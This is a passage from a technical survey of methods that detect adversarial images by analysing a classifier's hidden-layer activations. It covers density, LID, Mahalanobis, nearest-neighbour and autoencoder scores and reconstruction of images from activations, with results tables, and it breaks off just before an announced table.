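Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, went further and discarded the exact activations altogether. They compare each ReLU output in a late layer with one threshold, which gives a 0 or a 1, or with several thresholds, which gives one of four levels. The resulting code c records roughly which units are active. A support vector machine then compares it with stored codes cᵢ from clean and adversarial training images:

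f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2s²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of the stored example, αᵢ is its learned weight, b is a constant and s sets how quickly a stored example loses influence with distance. For codes of zeros and ones, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is the number of units in which c and cᵢ differ. With s² = 2, the weight of a stored example is multiplied by 0.37 if its code differs in 4 units, and by about 0.00005 if it differs in 40.

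This makes the detector difficult to attack in two ways. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and when an input's code is far from all the stored ones, there is almost no indication of which way to move the input. To make an attack possible, Lu and colleagues replaced the thresholds with smooth curves and increased s, but the attack then targets an approximation of the real detector.

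Against unaware attacks like those in its training set, SafetyNet performed about as well as the network of Metzen and colleagues, so the rounding seems to have lost little useful information. When Lu and colleagues trained both detectors on the L∞ version of BIM and tested them on other attacks, SafetyNet generalized better. They suggest that a coarse code leaves out subtle features specific to one attack.

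The results for adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 need more care. Lu and colleagues report the share of all attacked images that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. Their detailed counts also allow a second calculation, the share of successful foolings that escaped detection. In per cent:

| Attack | SafetyNet, all attacks | Subnetwork, all attacks | SafetyNet, successful foolings | Subnetwork, successful foolings |
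|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 20 | 21 | 50 | 34 |
| L2 | 19 | 12 | 63 | 31 |
| Fast gradient | 7 | 2 | 28 | 7 |
| DeepFool | 22 | 96 | 23 | 100 |

"Subnetwork" is the detector design of Metzen and colleagues. By the first measure, the two detectors perform similarly except against DeepFool, where SafetyNet is far better. By the second, SafetyNet misses more than the subnetwork under the other three attacks. SafetyNet's figure for the L2 attack is low mainly because 70% of those attacked images did not fool the classifier. That could mean it is hard to fool the classifier and the detector at once, or that the smoothed search worked poorly. On ImageNet, SafetyNet did better by both measures for most attacks. Under the L2 attack, for example, it missed 28% of the images that fooled the classifier, compared with 79% for the subnetwork.

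Lu and colleagues also noticed that adversarial images the classifier labelled with high confidence had more unusual activation codes and were easier to detect, while those that evaded the detector tended to receive low-confidence labels. They therefore added a rule that rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than a quarter of the probability of the first. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of DeepFool attacks that got through from 22% to 8%, and rejected about 7% of clean images.

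### All the dense layers at once

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) return to raw activations and a neural detector in *DLA* (dense-layer analysis). A dense layer is one in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. They join the activations of all of a classifier's dense layers into one long vector and feed it to an "alarm model", a network with five hidden layers. They train a separate alarm model for each attack, leaving out attacked images that failed to fool the classifier.

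They report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flags everything scores 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so 0.67 is the baseline for judging the results.

Each alarm model scored at least 0.975 on MNIST when tested on the attack it had trained on. On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from 0.73 for the Carlini-Wagner attack to 0.86 for DeepFool. On average, the CIFAR-10 alarm models flagged 22% of clean images and missed 16% of attacks. The worst case was the Carlini-Wagner attack on a ResNet, where the alarm model flagged 37% of clean images and missed 22% of attacks.

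Two control experiments help show what the alarm models respond to. When Sperl and colleagues added clean images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, the F1 scores dropped by at most about 10%, so the models were not merely detecting noise. They also trained an alarm model to recognise clean images that the classifier got wrong, but it failed, so the pattern the other models had learned was not a general sign of a wrong answer.

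Sperl and colleagues argue from their transfer results that the method will probably detect future attacks. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, a small convolutional network, alarm models trained on the fast gradient sign method, BIM, PGD or DeepFool reached 84% to 85% accuracy on one another's attacks, but only 57% to 59% on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is close to guessing. The first four attacks apparently leave similar traces in this classifier, so success across them is weak evidence that the method would detect an attack that leaves different traces.

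They also trained a combined alarm model on all the attacks at once, and describe it as superior. For the same classifier, it had an F1 score of 0.77 and an accuracy of 71% on fast gradient examples. On a balanced test set, these figures imply that it caught about 98% of the attacks but flagged about 57% of clean images. It probably raised so many false alarms because its training set contained several adversarial images for every clean one. Its higher F1 score of 0.93 on all attacks together comes from a test set in which attacks also greatly outnumber clean images.

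The adaptive test ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier and alarm model together. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 99% of the time but needed perturbations 62% larger than those that fooled the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84% of the time, and the average L2 distance rose from 0.14 to 5.06, enough to make the changes clearly visible. But the CIFAR-10 attack ran for at most 100 steps with 5 rounds of search for the constant c, compared with 3,000 steps and 20 rounds on MNIST. A longer search might have found much smaller perturbations.

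### Training against the attacker in 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, make the adaptive attacker part of training from the start, as Metzen and colleagues had done with their second detector. They keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. The verifier takes in the image and outputs its own class probabilities. The system rejects the image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer ŷ:

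A(x) = 1 − P_verifier(ŷ | x)

Each class has its own threshold for A, which the method sets so that about 5% of clean images exceed it.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use hidden-layer activations only during training. For each class, they select up to 256 activations from late layers that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial images targeted at it. The typical clean values of these activations form the class's signature. PGD then generates training attacks by minimising the classifier's loss on the target class r, minus the verifier's loss on the correct class y, plus a small penalty for activations that do not match the signature of r. The resulting images should fool both the classifier and the verifier while producing activations typical of class r. The verifier learns to assign these images their correct labels, and a further loss term keeps its predictions on clean images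 close to the classifier's. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, and its disagreement with the original classifier marks an input as adversarial.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared it with a plain activation-based detector, a logistic regression on hidden-layer outputs, and aimed a separate adaptive attack at each. All attacks used ε = 8/255, and only images that fooled the classifier counted. The bypass rate is the share of these that the detector accepted. In per cent:

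| Dataset | Verifier, AUROC | Verifier, bypass | Activation detector, AUROC | Activation detector, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79 | 57 | 3 | 98 |
| SVHN | 81 | 57 | 8 | 99 |
| STL-10 | 80 | 51 | 37 | 100 |

An AUROC of 3% means the attacker made the detector score almost every adversarial image as cleaner than a typical clean image. The verifier is much more robust, but it still accepts more than half of the successful attacks on every dataset.

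The detector's results were nearly the same for two other L∞ attacks that it was not trained on. However, an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack limited to an L2 distance of 3 bypassed it about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 38% of the time on STL-10.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed parts of the method one at a time and found that training against adaptive attacks accounts for almost all of the protection. Without it, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 1% in the run they used for this comparison. Removing the activation signatures raised the average AUROC from 79% to 83% and lowered the bypass rate from 57% to 51%. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images. With them, it averaged 86% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93% for the original classifier.

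## Scoring activations by their distance from clean data

A detector trained on attacked images learns the traces of the attacks in its training set. Another approach records the activations that clean images produce at each layer, then gives a new input one score per layer for how far its activations lie from the clean ones. A detector that uses one layer compares this score with a threshold. If it uses several layers, it usually combines the scores by logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum into a probability that the input is adversarial. Computing the scores requires only clean data, but fitting the weights normally requires attacked images too, so most of these detectors still depend on a choice of attack.

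### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues used kernel density as a score in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. If the classifier labels x as class t, the detector compares the activations of the last hidden layer, φ(x), with those of every training image xᵢ in class t:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The bandwidth σ determines which training images count as close. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum, one at distance 2 adds 0.018, and one at distance 3 adds almost nothing. A low total means few images of the predicted class produce similar activations.

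They followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of BIM. The density under the correct class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. The score can catch an image that has left its own class without fully reaching the new one, but it will miss an image that lands among the training images of the wrong class. For those cases, they also measured the classifier's uncertainty by running each image through the network 50 times, with dropout switching off a random selection of units each time, and recording how much the outputs varied.

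A logistic regression on the two numbers, trained on all the attacks, reached an AUROC of 93% on MNIST, 90% on SVHN and 86% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 72% for the fast gradient sign method to 95% for BIM run well past the class boundary.

The evidence on density alone conflicts. Feinman and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the density of 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner found that the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time, and concluded that the detector cannot work on CIFAR-10. Perturbation size may explain the disagreement. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version of the attack, and their perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.70, many times longer than the L2 version needs on CIFAR-10.

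### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two inputs can have the same density but differently arranged neighbours. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give an example in which a clean point and an adversarial point have equal kernel densities and equal average distances to their neighbours. Their alternative measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. For data spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. They estimate the dimension around x from the distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours:

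LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7, while four at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8. Doubling every distance changes neither result, so the score depends on the neighbours' relative distances and not on how far away they are.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to score higher than clean ones. The neighbours of a clean image should lie mostly on one low-dimensional surface. An adversarial image lies just off that surface and close to images of other classes, so its neighbours should come from several surfaces and together spread over more dimensions.

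To compute the score for a new input, they draw 100 clean images at random and find the 20 nearest at each layer, or 30 on SVHN. This gives one estimate per layer, including the softmax output. A logistic regression then learns to separate adversarial images from clean ones and from clean ones with random noise. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Score | Weights fitted on | Fast gradient | BIM, short | BIM, long | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
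|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Tested attack | 65 | 68 | 99 | 86 | 91 |
| Density | Fast gradient | 65 | 69 | 90 | 86 | 91 |
| Uncertainty | Tested attack | 71 | 82 | 97 | 87 | 91 |
| Uncertainty | Fast gradient | 71 | 82 | 3 | 87 | 91 |
| LID | Tested attack | 82 | 83 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| LID | Fast gradient | 82 | 82 | 92 | 90 | 93 |

Short BIM stops as soon as the label changes, and long BIM always takes 50 steps. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes a few influential pixels.

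LID had the highest AUROC for every attack, and it lost at most 8 points when the logistic regression was trained only on fast gradient examples. With that training, uncertainty scored 3% on long BIM, compared with the 97% above it. Fast gradient examples make the classifier less certain than clean images do, but long BIM pushes images so far into the wrong class that the classifier becomes more certain. Uncertainty still separates long BIM from clean images almost perfectly, but a detector trained on fast gradient examples ranks the two in reverse order.

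All these attacks used the gradients of the classifier under attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, instead made adversarial images with a different network and found LID ineffective on them. They also report that LID is limited when the attack's confidence setting varies, which Ma and colleagues had left for future work.

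### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID both use Euclidean distance, which treats every direction in the activations alike. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead measure distance relative to the normal variation of clean activations. From the training images they compute the mean activations μ_c of each class, and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The matrix describes how much each activation varies around its class mean and how the activations vary together. The score is

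M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the layer's output. M(x) is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so it is close to zero for typical clean inputs and strongly negative for unusual ones.

Take a layer with two activations and two classes, with means μ_A = (2, 3) and μ_B = (8, 3). Within each class, the first activation has a standard deviation of 2, the second has one of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. A clean image of class A produces (4, 3.1), and an adversarial image produces (7, 4). Their squared distances to the two classes are:

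clean to A: (4 − 2)²/2² + (3.1 − 3)²/0.2² = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25
clean to B: (4 − 8)²/2² + (3.1 − 3)²/0.2² = 4 + 0.25 = 4.25
adversarial to A: (7 − 2)²/2² + (4 − 3)²/0.2² = 6.25 + 25 = 31.25
adversarial to B: (7 − 8)²/2² + (4 − 3)²/0.2² = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25

The clean image therefore scores −1.25 and the adversarial image scores −25.25. A threshold of −6 would pass the clean image and flag the adversarial one. If each class followed a Gaussian distribution, about 5% of clean images would have a squared distance above 6 from their own class mean. Euclidean distance would rank the two images the other way round, because the adversarial image is 1.4 from the mean of B and the clean image is 2.0 from the mean of A.

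Correlations also affect the distance. If two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a deviation of (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1. A deviation of (1, −1) is just as long but has a squared distance of 20, because clean images rarely raise one of these activations while lowering the other.

The score gives the most weight to directions in which clean data varies least, which is where adversarial examples lie according to Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account. The score is also open to Li and Li's objection that an attacker can easily remove traces from directions the classifier barely uses.

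Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to the same form of classifier as softmax. Other distributions can also produce a softmax classifier, so this does not prove that the features are Gaussian, and they claim only that trained features might be. As evidence, they show that assigning each image to its nearest class by Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as the original classifier. This supports the class means and the covariance, but it barely tests how clean activations behave far from the means, which a detector also depends on.

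They refine the method by first moving the image a small step in the direction that raises M, much like a fast gradient attack in reverse. They also compute M at the end of each block of layers, after averaging every filter's output over all positions, and combine the results by logistic regression. In a test of detecting SVHN images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 94% but detected only 55% of the SVHN images at a false positive rate of 5%. Both refinements together raised these figures to 99% and 96%.

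### Fitting the weights on one attack and testing on another

For adversarial images, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on 10% of the test images and evaluated the detector on the rest. They did this once with the attack they were about to test and once with fast gradient examples only. In the table, the AUROC in per cent for the tested attack comes first and the one for fast gradient second:

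| Network and dataset | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 99 | 92 / 78 | 96 / 94 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 97 / 96 | 85 / 82 | 92 / 91 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 97 / 95 | 96 / 72 | 92 / 87 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 100 | 83 / 83 | 87 / 88 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99 / 98 | 78 / 76 | 87 / 86 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99 / 99 | 95 / 93 | 97 / 97 |

Changing the training attack lowered AUROC by at most two points on DenseNet, a 100-layer image classifier. On the 34-layer ResNet, it lowered AUROC for DeepFool by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on SVHN. A detector can thus have a much higher AUROC on the attack used to fit its weights than on a new attack, even when every mean and covariance comes from clean data.

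The other scores were less stable. The AUROC of LID against BIM on the CIFAR-100 ResNet fell from 97% to 56% when its weights came from fast gradient examples. The AUROC of a combination of kernel density and classifier confidence fell from 97% to 3% on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, a reversal like the one Ma and colleagues had seen.

In the paper's best-known comparison, on the Carlini-Wagner attack against the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the Mahalanobis score reached 95.8% and LID 82.2%. The introduction gives the 95.8% as a detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, but the results table lists it as an AUROC, which is a much weaker claim, as the SVHN test shows.

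### Labels of the nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use the labels of an input's neighbours instead of their distances. At each layer, they find the 75 training images with the most similar activations. For each possible label j, they count the neighbours across all layers that have some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not j

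The method computes the same count for a calibration set of 750 clean images, or 850 for a dataset of traffic signs, using each image's correct label. The p-value of label j is the share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j). The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers, for example, an input has 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are stop signs, the count for "stop sign" is the remaining 60. If 30 of the 750 calibration images have counts of 60 or more, the credibility is 30/750, or 4%. Rejecting every input with a credibility below 5% should flag at most about 5% of clean inputs, provided they come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Setting the threshold and combining the layers require no attacked images.

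The method also changes predictions. On clean images, its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the original classifier's. On adversarial images, the accuracies in per cent, with the original classifier first, were:

| Dataset | Fast gradient | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1 / 54.9 | 0.7 / 16.8 | 0.7 / 94.4 |
| SVHN | 9.3 / 28.6 | 4.7 / 17.9 | 4.7 / 80.5 |
| Traffic signs | 12.3 / 22.3 | 6.5 / 13.6 | 3.0 / 74.5 |

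Papernot and McDaniel attribute the recovered labels to the early layers, where an adversarial image's neighbours often still belong to its original class. The Carlini-Wagner attack stopped at the decision boundary because it was run with κ = 0, and its images kept more neighbours from the original class than BIM's did.

Most adversarial inputs had a credibility below 50%. This is weaker evidence of detection than it may appear, because under the calibration, up to half of clean inputs can also fall below 50%. On SVHN, the credibility of clean images spread across the whole range.

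Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, adapted the method for detection. They started from an adversarially trained classifier and added encoders that compress a layer's activations so that images of the same class lie close together. The detector then counts how many of the ten nearest training images have labels that differ from the classifier's prediction. On SVHN, its AUROC was 99% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 91% for PGD with ε = 0.05. The original method had neither the adversarial training nor the encoders, so these figures do not show how well it would detect attacks.

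### Autoencoders at several layers

A mean and a covariance can describe only simple shapes. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, replace them with an autoencoder for each chosen layer, which they train on clean activations alone. The autoencoder reconstructs activations, not images, and its output serves only to score the input. (Other autoencoders repair activations and return them to the classifier.)

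With encoder E and decoder D, each autoencoder provides two numbers for a layer's activations z:

reconstruction error = ‖z − D(E(z))‖²
code length = ‖E(z)‖₂

The error approximates how far the activations lie from the sheet of clean data, and the code length indicates how unusual their position along the sheet is. When Wójcik and colleagues increased ε, the error generally grew faster than the code length changed, and the error was also more useful for detection. Both results support the idea that attacks mainly push activations off the sheet.

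To combine layers, they tried a supervised detector and one that trains on clean images alone. The supervised version gives the full codes to a support vector machine trained on the attack under test. The clean-only version uses the two numbers per layer in an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that become isolated after few splits as outliers. The AUROCs in per cent, with the supervised version first, were:

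| Network and dataset | Fast gradient | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 95 | 86 / 78 | 95 / 74 | 97 / 77 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 80 | 78 / 71 | 96 / 73 | 98 / 71 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 100 / 99 | 99 / 95 | 95 / 89 | 97 / 90 | 97 / 84 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 78 | 100 / 98 | 91 / 65 | 98 / 68 | 100 / 94 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 96 | 88 / 62 | 96 / 62 | 97 / 87 |
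| DenseNet, SVHN | 100 / 97 | 100 / 94 | 97 / 84 | 98 / 85 | 99 / 94 |

The supervised version beat the Mahalanobis score in 26 of the 30 cases. All four exceptions were on ResNet, and three of them involved DeepFool.

Training without attacked images gave far worse results on the attacks that make the smallest changes. Little of the gap comes from the information lost by using two numbers per layer instead of a full code. When Wójcik and colleagues gave the supervised detector the same two numbers, its average AUROC fell by only about one point. Most of its advantage must therefore come from training on labelled examples of the attack, which teaches it which combinations of errors indicate an attack.

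### Which layers separate best

Wójcik and colleagues found the deepest layers most useful for detecting every attack except the fast gradient sign method, which was easiest to detect in an early block. According to them, activations under the stronger attacks stay close to the clean data for many layers and deviate visibly only near the output. Ma and colleagues also found that LID separated Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 best at the softmax output and hardly at all in the convolutional layers.

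Zizzo and colleagues found the opposite. Their detector worked best with encoders on the first two or three layers, and deeper encoders added little. The two results are compatible because the detectors measure different things. A neighbour-based detector checks whether the classifier's label differs from the labels of nearby training images. By the last layers, an adversarial image resembles the wrong class, so its neighbours' labels match the classifier's wrong label. Reconstruction error can keep growing in those layers, because activations can be closer to the wrong class than to the right one and still be unlike those of any clean image.

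It remains unclear which layers work best for distance scores. Lee and colleagues often got better separation from early blocks of DenseNet than from the last one. This included DeepFool attacks, for which Wójcik and colleagues favoured the deepest layers of the same architecture.

### Use in recent work

The Mahalanobis distance is still in regular use. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a standard score for detecting adversarial inputs and applies it to language model prompts. The features come from several layers, differ in scale and are strongly correlated, and Σ⁻¹ corrects for both the scale differences and the correlations. Inverting a covariance matrix becomes unreliable when there are few clean examples for the number of features, so the detector uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one that is safe to invert.

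Yousefi and Debroy's 2026 detector also scores activations with an autoencoder, and Rezaei's, from the same year, also looks for deviations along weak directions. Rezaei's score was less effective against Square, an attack that uses no gradients. Lee and colleagues and Wójcik and colleagues tested only attacks that follow the classifier's gradients, so their high AUROCs don't show whether their detectors would do any better against Square.

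## Training a network to reconstruct the image from activations

A reconstruction network turns a layer's activations into the image they would normally come from, whereas a distance score only measures how unusual those activations are. A person or a program can then compare the reconstructed image with the input. For an adversarial input, the reconstruction may resemble the input, an object of the wrong class, or neither, depending on the layer, the attack and the images used to train the network.

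### From activations back to pixels

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained networks to reconstruct images from the activations of AlexNet's five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8). They kept AlexNet's weights fixed and used a separate reconstruction network g for each layer. g takes the activations φ(x) that a training image x produces at that layer and outputs an image. Training adjusts g to bring this image closer to x.

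The network for fc8 has to turn 1,000 logits into 49,152 pixel values. It first passes them through three fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. It then arranges the last 4,096 outputs as a 4-by-4 grid with 256 values at each position, and five up-convolutional layers enlarge the grid:

4×4×256 → 8×8×256 → 16×16×128 → 32×32×64 → 64×64×32 → 128×128×3

An up-convolutional layer replaces each value with a 2-by-2 block that has the value in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. 5-by-5 filters then fill in the gaps. Because the activations of a convolutional layer already form a grid, the networks that reconstruct images from them start with three ordinary convolutional layers instead of fully connected ones. Training took 15 passes through ImageNet for the shallower layers and up to 60 for the deeper ones. A trained network reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds.

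The classifier and the reconstruction network can also be trained together. *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (Wu, Goodman and Ermon, 2021) uses a single g for all layers and adds its average reconstruction error to the classification loss, so the classifier is also trained to produce activations that g can decode. Accuracy did not fall in the paper's tests. The jointly trained classifier scored 97.8% on MNIST, compared with 97.1% for a standard network, and both networks scored 90.8% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

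For comparison, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights jointly with g. After joint training, g could rebuild images almost perfectly from conv5, and much better than before from the deeper layers. Much of the detail missing from their other reconstructions was therefore lost because AlexNet had been trained only to classify. But joint training produces a new classifier, so it can't be used to study how an existing one processes an attacked image.

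It is also possible to invert activations without training a second network. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and use gradient descent to find an image x whose activations match the given ones, φ₀. In simplified form, they minimise

‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The term R(x) penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The search took about 6 seconds per image on a graphics processor. It scores each candidate image on its activations and smoothness, and never compares it with the original picture.

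### What the loss rewards

The simplest loss for g is the squared error between its output and the target image. Suppose several training images x₁, x₂ and so on produce the same activations, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The network can return only one image v for all of them, and its expected error is

Σᵢ pᵢ‖v − xᵢ‖² = ‖v − m‖² + Σᵢ pᵢ‖xᵢ − m‖²,  where m = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

The last term does not depend on v, so the best output is the average, m. It is sharp where the images match and blurred where they differ. Dosovitskiy and Brox use the blur to measure how much variation a layer discards.

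The average can also contain details that are missing from the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to invert HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, which they computed from greyscale copies. The network still coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly in many cases because it had learned their usual colours. It left areas grey where it could not predict a colour, as with people in one photograph, and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

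Other losses penalise blur. As Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) explain in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, Dosovitskiy and Brox later added two terms to the pixel loss. With x̂ for the reconstruction, the three terms are

pixel: ‖x − x̂‖²
perceptual: ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖²
adversarial: log(1 − D(x̂))

F gives the activations of a layer in some network, so the perceptual term compares features such as textures and shapes instead of single pixels. D is a discriminator, a network trained alongside g to estimate the probability that an image is real. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between g and D, not to adversarial examples.) The third term falls from −0.1 to −2.3 as the discriminator's estimate for x̂ rises from 0.1 to 0.9. D can easily distinguish a blurred average from a real image, so this term pushes g towards sharp, realistic images, including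 details that are missing from g's input.

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, use an adversarial loss alone, which avoids having to balance three terms. Their discriminator also receives the logits z and scores an image x̄ by

D(x̄, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀ Ψ(x̄)

The discriminator computes a feature vector Ψ(x̄) from the image. The weights w₁ raise the score for features of natural-looking images, and W₂z raises it for features that fit these particular logits. Without the W₂z term, g could get a high score with any realistic image. The network g also receives 120 random numbers, so it can produce different images from the same logits.

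### How much of the image each layer keeps

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet. The first few layers stored the image almost completely. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers were photographically faithful, though they grew fuzzier with depth. The search returned arrangements of parts from the fully connected layers, and these parts resembled those in the original. For a photograph of a flamingo, inverting the last layers produced several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and scales.

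Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the original's, as a percentage of the typical distance between the activations of two different images. Averaged over 100 images, the error was 10% at conv1, 26% at conv5 and only 8.5% at fc8, even though the fc8 pictures were the least faithful. Many pictures produce nearly the same logits, so matching the logits is easy and is weak evidence that the picture is faithful. When they weakened the smoothness penalty, the error at fc8 fell to 5.3%, but the result barely resembled a natural image.

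Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the pixel error of their reconstructions grew with depth, and was about twice as large from fc6 as from conv5. Yet even their reconstructions from fc8 had the right colours and roughly the right layout, which Mahendran and Vedaldi's deep inversions had lost. The activations therefore still contained that information, but Mahendran and Vedaldi's search could miss it if another smooth image matched the activations about as well.

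Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every nonzero activation in fc6 with the same positive value, and the reconstruction hardly changed. Which units are active at that layer therefore carries nearly all the information about the image. This may help explain why SafetyNet could round late activations so coarsely and still detect attacks made without knowledge of the detector.

In the second test, they recoloured a photograph of a red apple. AlexNet labelled the red version "pomegranate", the green one "Granny Smith apple" and the blue one "croquet ball". They then reconstructed each version twice, once from only its five largest fc8 activations and once from all the others. The reconstruction depended mainly on the smaller activations, which correspond to classes the network had not predicted. An attack that changes the top prediction but barely changes the other logits may therefore have little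 effect on the reconstruction.

Teterwak and colleagues obtained much sharper 64-by-64 images from the logits of ResNet-152, a 152-layer classifier. The reconstructions mostly preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, but often changed left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects. For example, the reconstruction of a photograph of several hockey players could show a different number of players. Changing the random input to the reconstruction network g altered the same sort of detail, such as which side of a dog's face its body was on. Varying this input therefore helps to separate what the logits determine from what g fills in.

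Teterwak and colleagues also retrained Dosovitskiy and Brox's later design on the same logits. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the originals and chose Teterwak and colleagues' version 87.5% of the time. Some of the blur in earlier work must therefore have come from the reconstruction networks and not from missing information. But Dosovitskiy and Brox's design scored slightly better on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, with a distance of 0.309 compared with 0.314. Teterwak and colleagues suspect this is because that design trains on a very similar measure.

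### Sharper images from adversarially trained classifiers

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that adversarial training gives classifiers better features. They applied a gradient search to the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained classifier. According to Teterwak and colleagues, the recovered image depended less on where the search started, and the gradients changed it in visually meaningful ways.

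That result might arise because the activations of such a classifier contain more of the image, or because its gradients guide the search better. A trained reconstruction network helps to distinguish these explanations because it doesn't use the classifier's gradients. Teterwak and colleagues compared reconstructions from a standard ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one. Their four judges preferred those from the adversarially trained classifier 76.5% of the time, and its average LPIPS distance was 0.314, compared with 0.376 for the standard one.

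These results favour the first explanation, although the logits of an adversarially trained classifier could also be easier to decode without containing more information. The reconstructions were still far from exact. When Teterwak and colleagues fed reconstructions of correctly classified images back to the classifier, only 54% received the original label with the adversarially trained network and 49% with the standard one.

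### What adversarial images look like after reconstruction

An attack on a late layer should leave the early activations close to those of the original image. An image reconstructed from early activations should therefore look like the input, while one reconstructed from deep activations could look like something else. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence, using an attack designed to change the activations directly.

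Their attack starts from a source image S and a second image G, which they call the guide. It searches for an image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(G)‖²  subject to  ‖x − S‖∞ < δ

The result looks like the source to a person, but its activations at the chosen layer are close to the guide's. The attack was tested on the fc7 activations of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 random pairs of images and δ = 10 grey levels out of 255. The classifier gave the attacked image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never the source's.

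They then inverted the attacked images with Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. Reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source and those from higher layers more like the guide. The change usually began at the layer the attack had targeted. When they targeted conv3, the reconstruction from conv3 mixed the two images.

The distances between activations show a similar difference between layers. The table gives the distance that remained between the attacked image and the guide, as a percentage of the original distance between source and guide:

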